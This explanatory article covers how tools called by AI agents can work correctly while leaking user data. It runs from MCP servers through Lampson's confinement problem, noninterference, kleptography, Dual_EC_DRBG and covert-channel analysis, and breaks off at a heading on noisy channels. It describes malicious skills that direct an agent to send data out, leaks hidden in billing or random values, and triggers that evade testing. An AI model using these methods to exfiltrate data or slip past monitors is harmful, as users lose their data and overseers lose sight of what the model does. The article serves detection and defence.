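# Detecting tools that behave correctly while leaking information

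## How can a tool work correctly and still leak?

A leaking tool does the job its user wants and also passes the user's data to someone else. The problem has grown with the spread of AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, which are programs or remote services that send an email, query a database or search the web. People often install these tools from strangers. An email tool can deliver every message correctly and also send a hidden copy to its author, as the package postmark-mcp did in 2025. Because the emails arrive and the agent reports that it has sent them, nobody has a reason to look further.

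Computer scientists began studying programs that work correctly but leak information in the early 1970s, when many customers shared one large computer and ran each other's software on it. Later researchers found the same problem in programming languages and computer chips.

The user has a task and some private data, and the agent carries out the task. Each tool has an author, who sometimes also runs it. Leaked data goes to an outside receiver, who is often the author but could be someone who tampered with the author's code. The overseer is the person, organisation or monitoring system responsible for checking what the agent and its tools do. Someone running an agent on a laptop at home is both the user and the overseer, and is probably not a security expert.

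### How an agent calls a tool

A language model produces text and cannot open a file or send an email by itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only writes a structured request. Other software carries out the operation and puts the result into the conversation, where the model can read it.

Many applications format these requests with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in July 2026. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the protocol. The host is the application the user works in, such as a coding assistant, and it keeps a separate connection to each server.

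Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses a weather query as an example. The host first requests the server's list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. The weather tool requires a location and optionally accepts a choice of units. When the user wants the weather in San Francisco, the model picks the tool based on its description and writes a request with two arguments, "San Francisco" and "imperial". The host routes the request to the server, which returns a line of text (68°F, partly cloudy) that the model uses to answer.

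In this exchange the server received the name of a city, a choice of units and some technical details about the host, but not the rest of the conversation. Under the Model Context Protocol's design principles, a server should get only the context it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. This limit is weaker than it sounds because the server's author writes the schema, which determines what the tool requests. OpenAI warns developers that a server may request data they would not be comfortable sharing with whoever runs it. Many tools also need sensitive data to work, such as an email tool that has to receive the email.

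The host can ask a person to approve tool calls. The Model Context Protocol's tool specification recommends, but does not require, that applications show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, partly to prevent leaks, and that a human be able to refuse the call. OpenAI's interface requests approval by default before it shares data with a remote server, though developers can turn approvals off for servers they have come to trust. An approval prompt shows what goes into the tool but not what the tool does with the data afterwards, which is when a leak happens.

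### What else a local tool can reach

Some servers run on the user's own machine, as packages that the host starts when it needs them. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, notes that these local servers run under the user's identity and inherit the user's files and process environment, which is a group of settings that often includes passwords and access keys. So even if the weather tool receives only a city through the protocol, it may also be able to open the documents folder, read saved credentials and connect to any address on the internet, none of which the protocol restricts.

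On Android phones, the operating system controls each app's access to the camera and microphone, and tells the user when an app wants access. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) finds that MCP servers have no such system-level control, and that each server's developer decides what checks to make, with some making none.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, measured how much of this access servers use. They scanned the source code of 2,562 servers for calls to sensitive functions and found network functions in 1,438, system functions (such as starting other programs) in 1,237, and file functions in 613. They present these as counts of threats, which seems too strong, because a weather tool has to use the network and a document search tool has to read files. The counts are better evidence of how little we can tell about a tool from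 its permissions, since a tool that leaks and one that doesn't can need exactly the same access.

Agents can also load skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, for a kind of task. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill may direct its model Claude to send data out. The agent then leaks the data itself, possibly through tools that work as intended, and an overseer who inspects only those tools will find nothing wrong.

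### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson described the same situation half a century earlier in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). In his example, a customer on a shared computer wants to run a service, which is someone else's program. Lampson observed that even if the computer's access controls work perfectly, so that the service sees only the data the customer gives it, the service can still harm the customer in two ways. It may not perform as advertised, or it may leak, which means sending the customer's input to the service's owner. The confinement problem is how to prevent the leak.

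When a service performs badly, the customer can keep the wrong outputs as evidence for a compensation claim. If the service leaks, Lampson wrote, "there will generally be no indication" that anything has happened. Users complain about a broken tool, leave bad reviews and stop using it, but these pressures work poorly against leaks. A leaking tool that works well gets good reviews and more users, and so collects more data.

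Lampson then listed ways for a service to leak. A service with a memory can store the data and give it to its owner the next time the owner calls. It can write the data to a file that the owner can read, or send a message to another program that the owner controls. It can also encode information in the bill for the service. Another route is file locks, which stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The owner's program tries to open a file that the service may have locked, and whether the attempt succeeds reveals one bit. Finally, a service can vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that a program running alongside it can detect the changes in speed. This signal is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding will transmit information reliably as long as the service has any effect on the system.

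### Three kinds of channel

Lampson sorted these paths into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outside program can read, such as files. Lampson included file locks in this group because a lock behaves like a tiny shared memory. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce and its owner is supposed to see. Covert channels are effects that nobody meant for communication, such as the load on the machine.

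A bill is a legitimate channel that can also leak data. The owner of the service has to receive a copy to collect payment. Suppose that eight different bills for a given job would all look plausible to the customer. The service can choose among them according to the data to be leaked, and an owner who knows the code can recover that data from the bill. Each call can therefore leak up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Leaking a 128-bit encryption key would take 43 calls, and the customer might check every bill without finding anything to dispute.

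A bill chosen from *N* plausible ones can carry log₂ *N* bits, so the leak shrinks much more slowly than the number of plausible bills. Cutting that number from 1,024 to 8 removes more than 99% of the options but only reduces the leak from ten bits per call to three. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take much stronger measures. The same reasoning applies to any report that a tool has to send to its author, such as a usage count for billing.

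### Lampson's rules

The measures first require that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. Total isolation, which forbids the program to call any other program, is then enough to prevent every leak, but it would also stop a weather tool from looking up the weather. Lampson admitted that total isolation is quite impractical, because even opening a file involves a call to the operating system, and merely sharing the processor has effects that other programs can notice.

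Lampson's second rule, transitivity, is more permissive. A confined program may call another program if the customer trusts that program or if it is confined in the same way. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it, and its designers have to find and block every path that runs through it. Storage channels are fairly easy to block once someone has found them. With the file locks, for example, the system can give the confined program its own copy of the file, so the owner's program cannot detect whether anyone is reading. Finding every channel is harder, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would do so in a system of even moderate complexity.

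For legitimate and covert channels the rule is masking, which means that the caller, not the service, determines what goes into the channel. Under this rule customers write their own bills, an arrangement Lampson compared to a purchase order. The seller publishes its prices, the customer works out the sum, and the seller can decline the job. Because the service doesn't choose the bill, it can't use the bill to send a message.

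Masking a covert channel requires one more rule, enforcement, under which the operating system must make the program's visible behaviour match what the caller specified. For example, it might slow the program down or add pointless disk accesses so that the load looks the same whatever the data. This can add a lot of overhead. If the customer can accept some leakage, an alternative with less overhead is to bound the channel's capacity, which is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Whether that is good enough depends on the size of the secret. With the three-bit bill and a limit of ten calls a day, a service could never leak a large photo collection, but it could leak the 128-bit key in five days.

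None of these rules requires knowing whether the program is malicious. Lampson said explicitly that confinement is a constraint on a program while it runs, not a property of the program itself. Confinement prevents leaks, so an overseer who can confine a program thoroughly has less need to detect them. Most overseers can't, because most useful tools have to communicate with the outside world.

### Undeclared transmissions, covert channels and side channels

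The vocabulary has changed since 1973. Jonathan Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* noted that Lampson's "covert channels" had excluded both storage and legitimate channels. By Millen's time, researchers used the term for both storage and timing channels, and called the misuse of legitimate channels "information hiding". The categories are still not fixed. Lampson classed file locks as a storage channel, while Shmatikov's lecture slides in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* list locks as covert channels, alongside power consumption.

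Tools that agents call can leak information through undeclared transmissions, covert channels and side channels. An undeclared transmission is data sent over an ordinary connection without the user's knowledge. The hidden copy of an email is one example, and anyone who looked at the outgoing mail would see it. A covert channel is a path not meant for communication that a sender deliberately uses to pass information, like the load on Lampson's shared computer. A side channel is an observable by-product of a computation, such as its timing or power use, that reveals information whether or not anyone intended it to. If a tool takes longer to search a large medical record than a small one, someone who can time the search learns something about the patient, even though the tool's author did nothing wrong.

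People often use "side channel" loosely for all three, which causes trouble for detection because a method that finds one can miss another. A record of outgoing connections can expose an undeclared transmission, but it may show nothing odd when a tool uses a covert channel, since the tool could need every connection listed. A search for malicious code will not find a side channel that doesn't involve any.

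### When the author runs the tool

Lampson's rules assume that the customer's side controls the machine the service runs on, which is true for a local tool. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends starting local servers in a sandbox, which restricts their access to files and the network. This is a partial version of Lampson's isolation. An overseer can also read a local tool's code and monitor what it connects to.

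A remote tool runs on machines that its author or another operator controls, and the host reaches it over the internet. Padilla cites a scan that found more than 21,000 publicly reachable MCP endpoints by May 2026. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) used a stricter test, contacting each candidate address to check that a server responded properly, and confirmed 7,973. A remote server receives the arguments of each call and has access to any accounts the user links to it, but it cannot browse the user's laptop. Users usually link accounts through OAuth, a standard way to give a service access to an account without sharing the password.

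Running a tool on a remote server makes the user's machine safer but leaves the overseer less able to see what the tool does. A remote server fails Lampson's precondition because it can remember everything it receives, and its operator can read that memory. The leak needs no secret connection from the user's machine, because the data reaches the server through the normal connection for a legitimate purpose. The operator can then copy it there, where neither the agent nor the overseer can look. OpenAI reminds developers that once data reaches an MCP server, the server's own retention policy applies.

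Remote tools can also change without notice. According to Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different*, a malicious operator can alter a remote tool's description at will or on a timer, while a local tool changes only when the user installs an update. Users can check the tool again when they update it, though Schneider thinks few do.

With a remote tool, the overseer can mainly control what data is sent to it. OpenAI advises developers to log the data they send to MCP servers and review it periodically. It also recommends using a server run by the company that provides the service, rather than a third party's server that relays requests to that company. For example, the payment company Stripe runs its own server for Stripe accounts. Stripe already holds the payment data, so using its server does not add another company that could leak it.

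## Why can correct outputs not show that nothing leaks?

A functional test gives a tool an input and checks that it returns the right output. Passing such tests is hardly any evidence against a leak, because they cover what the tool returns to the user, and leaked data goes to someone else.

An overseer who also records everything that leaves the tool can still miss a leak, because a safe tool and a leaking tool can produce byte-for-byte identical records. To explain how, we need an exact definition of a program that doesn't leak.

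### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines noninterference, the property most later work starts from. One group of users doesn't interfere with a second group if the second always sees exactly what it would have seen had the first done nothing.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restated this formally. A computer starts in a fixed state and may change state with each command it receives. Let *α* be any sequence of commands from its users, and let *v* be an observer. Delete from *α* every command given by people who must not influence *v*, and call the remainder purge(*α*, *v*). The system is secure if, for every sequence *α* and every command *a* that *v* might give next,

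output(*α*, *a*) = output(purge(*α*, *v*), *a*),

where output(*α*, *a*) is the response *v* gets to *a* after the commands in *α*. On Lampson's shared computer, *v* would be the owner of the service, and the deleted commands would be the customer's. If the owner gets the same responses with and without those commands, nothing about the customer has reached the owner.

Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, gives a version that suits a single program better. Sort the program's variables into high ones, which are secret, and low ones, which the observer can see. Take any two starting memories *μ* and *ν* that agree on the low variables, and run the program *P* on each. *P* satisfies noninterference if the final memories also agree on the low variables, provided both runs finish. Writing =ʟ for "agree on the low variables", the condition is

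if *μ* =ʟ *ν*, then *P*(*μ*) =ʟ *P*(*ν*).

This means that changing the secrets changes nothing the observer can see. For a tool, the high variables hold the user's data and the low variables hold whatever reaches the tool's author.

### Why one run is never enough

Smith's example is a tax program that a user downloads from a vendor. It files the user's return and sends billing information to the vendor, so the vendor has a legitimate reason to receive something each time. Suppose two versions both prepare the return correctly. Version A always sends billing code 1. Version B sends code 1 if the user's income is above $50,000 and code 0 otherwise.

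| User's income | Tax return from A | Tax return from B | Code sent by A | Code sent by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | Correct | Correct | 1 | 1 |
| $40,000 | Correct | Correct | 1 | 0 |

Users get identical tax returns from both versions, but only version B lets the vendor tell the two incomes apart. An overseer who tests with an income of $60,000 gets the same record from A and B, so no analysis of that record can show which version produced it. A single test at $40,000 doesn't reveal the leak either, because a harmless program might always send code 0. Any single run of B could have come from some harmless program, so the overseer can detect the leak only by comparing runs.

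Clarkson and Schneider generalize this point in *Hyperproperties* (2009). They call the record of one run a trace. Some security rules apply to each trace separately, such as a rule that a program may not write to the network after reading a file. A monitor can enforce that rule by watching one run at a time, though it would also stop a tool from emailing an attachment. But under noninterference, whether one trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the program can produce. Clarkson and Schneider call a property of a whole set of traces a hyperproperty, and every information-flow policy they examined is one.

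If a program makes no random choices, two runs with the same low inputs but different low outputs prove a leak. Two runs that agree prove very little, since another pair of secrets might give a different result. To prove that no pair of secrets produces different low outputs when the low inputs match, a verifier can use self-composition, which joins the program to a copy of itself with renamed variables. The verifier then shows that if the low variables of both copies start equal, they end equal, whatever the high variables contain. This is a claim about single runs of the combined program, so ordinary proof methods apply. Testers can also compare paired runs without a proof.

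Random choices make the comparison harder, because two runs with the same secret can differ. Smith repeats an example by John McLean in which the secret is a number from 1 to 100, and a coin flip decides whether a public variable ends up holding the secret or a random number from the same range. The list of possible outputs is the same for every secret, so it reveals nothing. But the secret appears with probability 101/200 and every other number with probability 1/200, so an observer who guesses that the variable holds the secret is right just over half the time. To catch this leak, a tester has to run the program many times for each secret and compare how often each number appears.

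### What counts as seeing, and what counts as leaking

Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, point out that whether a system protects secrets depends on what an attacker is assumed to be able to observe. Smith describes a program by Johan Agat that seems to do the same amount of work whatever the secret is. On one server it took twice as long when the secret was zero, because of how the data fitted into the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. An observer who can time the program can therefore learn something about the secret, even though the final values don't reveal it.

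Noninterference is also stricter than most users want. A password checker violates it, since rejecting a wrong guess reveals that the password is something else. An email tool violates it by sending the email. Rushby's report deals with policies that let information out only through a named component, such as an encryption device. That is closer to what someone using an email tool wants, which is for the message to leave only through the mail server. But someone has to write such a policy for each tool, and Smith warns that it is hard to allow small leaks without giving a malicious program room to leak too much.

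### Leaks that wait for a trigger

Comparing runs helps only if one of the runs sets off the leak. A tool might leak only when its input contains a particular value, and behave perfectly the rest of the time. (Malicious circuits in chips can wait for triggers in the same way.)

Suppose the trigger is one particular value of a 32-bit field. The field has 2³² possible values, or about 4.3 billion. The chance that at least one of *n* random tests hits the trigger is

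1 − (1 − 2⁻³²)ⁿ,

which for a million tests comes to about 0.02%. A tester who ran a million tests and found nothing would have learned almost nothing about whether such a trigger exists.

Random testing needs about three billion tests for an even chance of hitting a 32-bit trigger. That takes about 50 minutes on a local tool that can handle a million tests a second, but more than nine years on a remote tool limited to ten a second. Each extra bit doubles the number of tests needed, so a 64-bit trigger would take about 400,000 years even at a million tests a second.

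These figures assume that the tester picks inputs at random and that the trigger is equally likely to be any value. A real trigger could be an ordinary value, such as a date or one customer's name. Realistic test data might then set it off by chance, but nobody can calculate the odds without knowing the trigger. The operator of a remote tool doesn't need a trigger in the input and can turn the leak on after the tests have finished.

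### Can a checker read the code instead?

Someone who reads the code may easily see a trigger that testing would never hit. But no automatic checker can correctly decide for every program whether it satisfies noninterference. The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop.

No checker can correctly decide for every program whether it leaks a secret. Given any program *P* that doesn't use the secret, we can write a new program that runs *P* and, if *P* stops, copies the secret to a public variable. The new program leaks exactly when *P* stops, so a perfect leak checker could decide whether *P* stops, which Turing proved no procedure can do for every *P*. In *Decidability and Proof Systems for Language-Based Noninterference Relations*, Dam proved that several common versions of noninterference are undecidable even for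 a simple programming language with parallel threads.

So every real checker will miss some leaks, reject some harmless programs or sometimes fail to give an answer. Checkers can still work on particular programs or on restricted classes of them.

One such class is systems with a finite number of states. Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues showed in *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference* that a computer can check Goguen and Meseguer's definition for these systems in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of states. The work can still be large, because each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states. A program with 32 bits of memory, far less than any useful tool needs, can have more than four billion.

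*On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) classifies checking for leaks as coNP-complete for programs without loops whose variables are all true or false. Two inputs that reveal a leak can be checked quickly, but no known polynomial-time method always finds such a pair or rules one out. *On the Decidability of Model-Checking Information Flow Properties* proves that adding an unlimited stack, the memory programs use for nested function calls, can make checking impossible again for a broad family of information-flow properties.

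Another option is to check a stricter property. Dam found one that is decidable, as long as a computer can settle questions about the program's arithmetic. It requires two runs to look alike to the observer after every step, even if other programs alter the public variables. However, it rejects some harmless programs. For example, a program might set a public variable to 0 and then copy the secret only if that variable equals 1. It never leaks when run alone, but it fails the stricter test because another program could change the variable in between. Smith describes typing rules that also reject many safe programs, though every program that passes them satisfies noninterference.

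People can also write proofs by hand using Goguen and Meseguer's unwinding theorem, which replaces the claim about all possible sequences of commands with conditions on single steps. Each step must preserve the observer's view of the system, and a step by someone who must not influence the observer must leave that view unchanged. Eggert and colleagues note that finding a suitable description of the observer's view takes a lot of ingenuity.

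All of these methods need the program's code or a model of how it works. The overseer of a remote tool usually has neither.

### Leaks that no feasible test can detect

An overseer without the code treats the tool as a black box, choosing the inputs and looking at the outputs. Cryptographers have proved that for some components, no feasible number of such tests can detect a leak.

Gustavus Simmons introduced the idea in 1983 with a story about two prisoners. The warden will carry their messages only if he can read them. The prisoners fear that he will forge messages, so they add authentication codes. Simmons showed that if several codes are valid for the same message, the prisoners can hide a second message in their choice of code. The warden sees a harmless text with a valid code, so he has no reason to object. Simmons called this a subliminal channel, and it uses the same freedom of choice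 as Lampson's bill.

In the 1990s Adam Young and Moti Yung applied the idea to cryptographic products that their makers had subverted, and named the field kleptography. Such a product can contain a public key for which only the attacker holds the private key. An investigator who takes the product apart may discover that it leaks but still be unable to read the leaked data.

*Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) describes precisely what a tester can and can't detect in symmetric encryption, where the sender and receiver share one secret key. In the paper's model, an attacker replaces the sender's encryption software with a subverted version containing an extra key that only the attacker knows. By definition, the receiver's normal software must still decrypt every message correctly, so the subverted version passes any test that only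 checks decryption.

The tester then plays a game in which a hidden coin flip decides whether they get the honest software or the subverted version. They know the users' keys but not the attacker's, can encrypt any messages, and must guess which version they have. If they guess correctly with probability *p*, their advantage is 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for always guessing correctly.

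Bellare and colleagues proved a result for encryption schemes that make random choices and keep no memory between messages, which includes many in everyday use. For any such scheme, some subverted version lets the attacker recover a user's key by watching encrypted traffic, while a tester who makes *q* encryptions has an advantage of at most

*q*/2ᵈ + *ε*, where *d* = 2ʳ

and *r* is the number of random bits the scheme uses per message. With only seven random bits, *d* is 128, and a million tests bring the first term to about 3 × 10⁻³³. Running a billion times as many tests would still leave it near 3 × 10⁻²⁴. More testing can eventually find a trigger, but here it makes practically no difference.

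The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The second term, *ε*, is negligible only if pseudorandom functions are secure. These are standard cryptographic components whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.
- The proof requires that different random choices produce different encrypted messages, or at least that the choices spread evenly over them.
- The subverted software must have fresh randomness each time. Resetting it gives the tester a somewhat better chance, though Bellare and colleagues doubt that this would lead to detection in practice.
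- The tester sees only inputs and outputs, not the code or the timing.

Comparing paired runs doesn't help either. Even honest encryption violates noninterference, because the encrypted message depends on the original message and the key. The honest and leaking versions therefore both produce outputs that vary with the secrets and look random.

Bellare and colleagues conclude that the attacker has forced anyone trying to detect the leak to reverse-engineer the code. They add that published code might not be much safer, because cryptographic libraries are very complicated and few experts review them.

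The theorem covers only encryption, and many tools don't encrypt anything themselves. But a tool that attaches a random identifier to each request is similarly free to choose a value that outsiders can see, and black-box tests would probably fail to detect a leak there for the same reason.

### Taking the choice away

One defence against undetectable leaks that rely on free choices is to remove those choices. Bellare and colleagues say that a scheme has unique ciphertexts if, at each point in a conversation, the receiver will accept only one encrypted form of any given message. They proved that no subverted version of such a scheme can leak anything to the attacker through its encrypted messages, as long as the receiver can still decrypt them. The attacker's advantage is exactly zero, however much computing power they have. Since only one output is correct, subverted software that produces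 correct outputs must produce the same ones as the honest software.

Correct outputs can rule out a leak through their content when there is only one correct output. Even if the honest software is deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same choice, subverted software can send a signal by choosing another encrypted form that the receiver would accept. Sender and receiver also have to keep track of their place in the conversation, because otherwise a repeated message would look the same each time it was encrypted and reveal the repetition.

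The equivalent for a tool's outgoing requests is a fixed format. For example, a request for the weather in San Francisco can have a single permitted form, and a gateway can reject anything else. A request that contains free text can't be restricted this way.

The guarantee that Bellare and colleagues prove does not cover timing or the rest of the communication protocol, where other random values could carry the key. It also applies only to the encryption software. Armour and Poettering, in *Subverting Decryption in AEAD*, found that an attacker who subverts the decryption software can leak keys even from schemes that researchers had considered resistant. Colombo and Vizár (2025), in *(Im)Possibility of Symmetric Encryption against Coordinated Algorithm Substitution Attacks and Key Exfiltration*, note that earlier work had treated subverted encryption and the direct theft of keys separately,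 though an attacker could combine them.

In 2015, Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz proposed the reverse firewall for protocols that need randomness. It sits between a possibly subverted computer and the network, and replaces the random part of each outgoing message with fresh randomness of its own. This removes any signal hidden in the original random choice while keeping the message valid. The firewall doesn't need to know the user's secrets or detect whether the computer is subverted. However, it only works with protocols whose messages an outsider can re-randomise without breaking them, which rules out many existing ones.

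Starting in 2016, Alexander Russell, Qiang Tang, Moti Yung and Hong-Sheng Zhou developed another approach, which splits the component into parts. One part generates random numbers, and another does everything else deterministically. A tester can compare the deterministic part with a trusted specification, because each input has only one correct output. Random numbers are harder to check, so the user can combine the outputs of separate generators, assuming the generators can't coordinate. The user also has to trust whatever joins the parts. A deterministic part that misbehaves only on rare inputs could still pass the tests, so splitting works best when the tester knows what inputs the part will receive in use.

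Like Lampson's rules, these defences don't depend on finding out whether the component is malicious.

### The case of Dual_EC_DRBG

Software makes encryption keys from random numbers, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In the early 2000s the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. It appeared in a draft American standard in June 2004, according to Niederhagen's slides *Dual EC*. The security company RSA made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in its BSAFE software library the same year. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards for the US government, published the generator in June 2006.

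By then researchers had found a flaw in its outputs. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen showed how to predict individual bits with an advantage of 0.0011 over chance, according to Wikipedia's *Dual EC DRBG*. In *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, Schneier thought the bias was too small to make the generator unusable but still a cause for concern.

In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson described a much more serious problem in a short talk at a cryptography conference. The generator uses two fixed constants, and they showed that whoever chose the constants could have obtained a matching secret number in the process. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, someone with that number would need only 32 bytes of output to predict what the generator would produce next. Others had noticed this earlier but had not publicized it.

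The small bias was visible in the outputs, but the back door was not. Experts studying the published design found that a back door was possible, but they could not tell from the design whether anyone had kept the secret number. Generating the constants by a procedure that anyone could check would have removed the suspicion. *Dual EC* (2015) recounts how changes that would have destroyed the back door did not end up in the standard.

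The evidence about intent came six years later, from people and documents. In September 2013 news organisations reported on files leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Project Bullrun writes that these reports "appeared to confirm" that the NSA had created the generator with a back door. Reuters later reported that RSA had made the generator the default under secret contracts worth $10 million, which RSA denied. Matthew Green's *The strange story of "Extended Random"* calls the back door likely and "effectively confirmed", but cautions that absolute proof is never available in such cases, because some innocent explanation could always more or less fit the evidence. Even without such proof, NIST recommended against using the generator in September 2013, as Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) reported, and dropped it from the draft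 of the revised standard the following April.

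## How are covert channels found, and how much can they carry?

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. It required the makers of high-security computer systems to search for covert channels and estimate how fast each one could leak information.

These systems held data at several levels of secrecy. The operating system let information flow up, from unclassified to secret, but not down. Nobody could check every application for malicious code, so designers assumed that a program handling secret files might signal to an accomplice at a lower level. The operating system blocked the direct routes, such as files and messages, so the remaining routes were covert channels.

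The Orange Book graded systems from class D, the lowest, up to A1. According to the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), developers had to search thoroughly for storage channels from class B2 upward. Class B3 added timing channels, and A1 also called for formal methods.

Covert channel analysis examines the platform, not the programs that run on it. It identifies ways any program could signal, but doesn't show whether a particular program is doing so.

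### The shared resource matrix

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) proposed a widely used method for finding covert channels. The analyst draws up a table of every attribute of every resource that two programs can share, such as a file's size or whether it is locked, against the operations that programs can perform. The analyst then marks each cell with R if the operation reads the attribute and M if it modifies it.

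Kemmerer's example is a small system in which programs share files. A program must open a file before reading it and lock it before writing to it, and it can't lock a file that another program has open. Here is part of the matrix, where "current readers" means the system's list of programs that have the file open:

| Attribute of the file | Write | Read | Lock | Open | Ask if open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
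| Security class | | | R | R | R |
| Contents | M | R | | | |
| Locked or not | R | | R, M | R | |
| Current readers | | R | R | R, M | R |

One program can signal another only by changing something the other can notice, so only rows with both an R and an M matter. That rules out the security class, which never changes. The contents row has both letters, but the access rules already control who may read and write the contents, so only the lock and the list of readers remain.

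Suppose a secret program may read an unclassified file but not write to it, and an unclassified program may write to it. When the secret program opens the file, it joins the list of readers, and the unclassified program's attempt to lock the file fails. A failed attempt can stand for 1 and a successful one for 0, so the secret program has passed one bit to the unclassified program. Lampson had already described leaks through file locks, but Kemmerer's procedure finds them systematically, and other people can check the result.

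Some reads are indirect. Suppose a login operation reads the password file and then updates a list of active users. Any operation that reads the list might learn something about the passwords, so the analyst adds an R for the password file to that operation's column. The analyst or a program repeats this until no new entries appear.

For a storage channel to exist, both programs must have access to the same attribute, the sender must be able to change it, the receiver must be able to detect the change, and the two must have some way to take turns. The matrix helps with the first three conditions. For the fourth, the analyst has to devise a working sequence of operations, which Kemmerer says takes "imagination and insight".

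People disagree about whether the matrix also finds timing channels. UT Austin's *Detecting Covert Channels* says it doesn't. Kemmerer added the system clock as a row and found a channel in the way programs share the processor. The National Computer Security Center thought the matrix applied to timing channels in principle but gave no specific help in finding them.

Kemmerer reports using the method on the design of a secure network device. The fastest channel it revealed could carry 5,000 bits per second, and a typical one could carry 20. The designers then blocked or slowed the channels. He says the matrix increases confidence that an analyst has found every channel but doesn't guarantee it. The method is still taught, and a course at UC Davis (2026) lists it alongside noninterference and information-flow analysis.

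### Potential and real channels

Many of the potential channels found on paper turn out to be useless. In UNIX, for example, starting a new process changes a counter in the system's table of open files, so the analyst marks an M, for "modify", in the matrix. But other programs can't see the counter. They can only tell whether the table is full, and changing the counter doesn't affect that, so it can't be used to pass information.

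Shieh (1999), in *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems*, explains that analysts usually look for covert channels by studying a design or source code without running it, so they may identify a channel that depends on a condition that never occurs when the system runs. To show that a channel is real, they have to find a sequence of operations that actually sends a signal.

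False alarms are a bigger problem for information-flow analysis, which traces how the value of one variable can affect another. The National Computer Security Center reports that on SCOMP, a secure system made by Honeywell, there were 68 flows that the tool could not prove safe, but only 14 of them caused covert channels. Another tool flagged 117 flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false alarms.

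Analysts also miss channels when they work from incomplete descriptions. The Center compared a matrix built from the manuals for Xenix, a version of UNIX, with an automated analysis of the source code of its high-security edition, Secure Xenix. The manuals left out about half of the relevant operations for one shared variable and about a third for another. Reading the source code finds more but takes much longer. One analysis of Secure Xenix by hand took two programmer-years. Source code also doesn't reveal channels in the hardware.

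It is hard to know when a list of covert channels is complete. On Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, one developer recalls realising that any dynamically shared resource is a channel. If one program has to wait because of what another is doing, it can measure the wait.

### Capacity without noise

After finding a channel, the analyst works out its capacity. The simplest case is a noiseless channel, in which the receiver always gets the signal the sender sent.

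Suppose the sender has two signals, one taking 1 unit of time and the other taking 2. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of different messages that take exactly *t* units. Each message starts either with the short signal, leaving *t* − 1 units for the rest, or with the long one, leaving *t* − 2. So

*N*(*t*) = *N*(*t* − 1) + *N*(*t* − 2).

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step. Choosing one of *N*(*t*) messages conveys log₂ *N*(*t*) bits, so over a long period the channel carries about log₂ 1.618 ≈ 0.69 bits per unit of time.

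In general, if the signals take times *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₖ and the sender can use them in any order, the capacity is log₂ *x*, where *x* is the largest root of

*x*^(−*t*₁) + *x*^(−*t*₂) + … + *x*^(−*t*ₖ) = 1.

A sender who uses the short and long signals equally often sends one bit every 1.5 units on average, or 0.67 bits per unit. To reach 0.69 bits per unit, the sender has to use the short signal about 62% of the time.

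In a real computer, the time a signal takes often depends on the signal before it. Jonathan Millen adapted Claude Shannon's mathematics to covert channels of this kind in 1989, and the National Computer Security Center applied Millen's method to two channels in Secure Xenix. In one of them, a program signals another by filling a table of file records, which makes the other program's attempt to open a file fail. This channel had a capacity of 47.63 bits per second.

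The other channel uses the rule that nobody can delete a directory with files in it. An unclassified program that tries to delete a secret directory learns whether a secret program has put anything there. A failed deletion took about three seconds, so this channel is much slower. The Center's guide gives its capacity as 0.512 bits per second, but this seems to be an arithmetic mistake, since the root printed beside it gives 0.744. A rougher method in the same guide, based on average times, gives 0.572, which could not be right if the capacity were 0.512.

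The choice of code can greatly affect how much a channel carries. Kemmerer considered two programs taking turns on a processor, where each switch takes a millisecond and the sender signals by how many microseconds it runs. Sending one bit per turn gives 998 bits per second. Sending more bits per turn requires fewer switches, but each extra bit doubles the number of running times the sender needs. The rate peaks at 6,369 bits per second with eight bits per turn and falls to 243 with sixteen.

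Programs can also combine channels. Shieh describes a UNIX file-creation operation that either succeeds or fails with one of three error messages, each corresponding to a different shared resource. The four possible outcomes carry 2 bits per call, while each resource alone carries 1 bit. An analyst who rates each channel separately can therefore underestimate the leak. The Orange Book didn't require developers to consider combinations.

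### Capacity with noise

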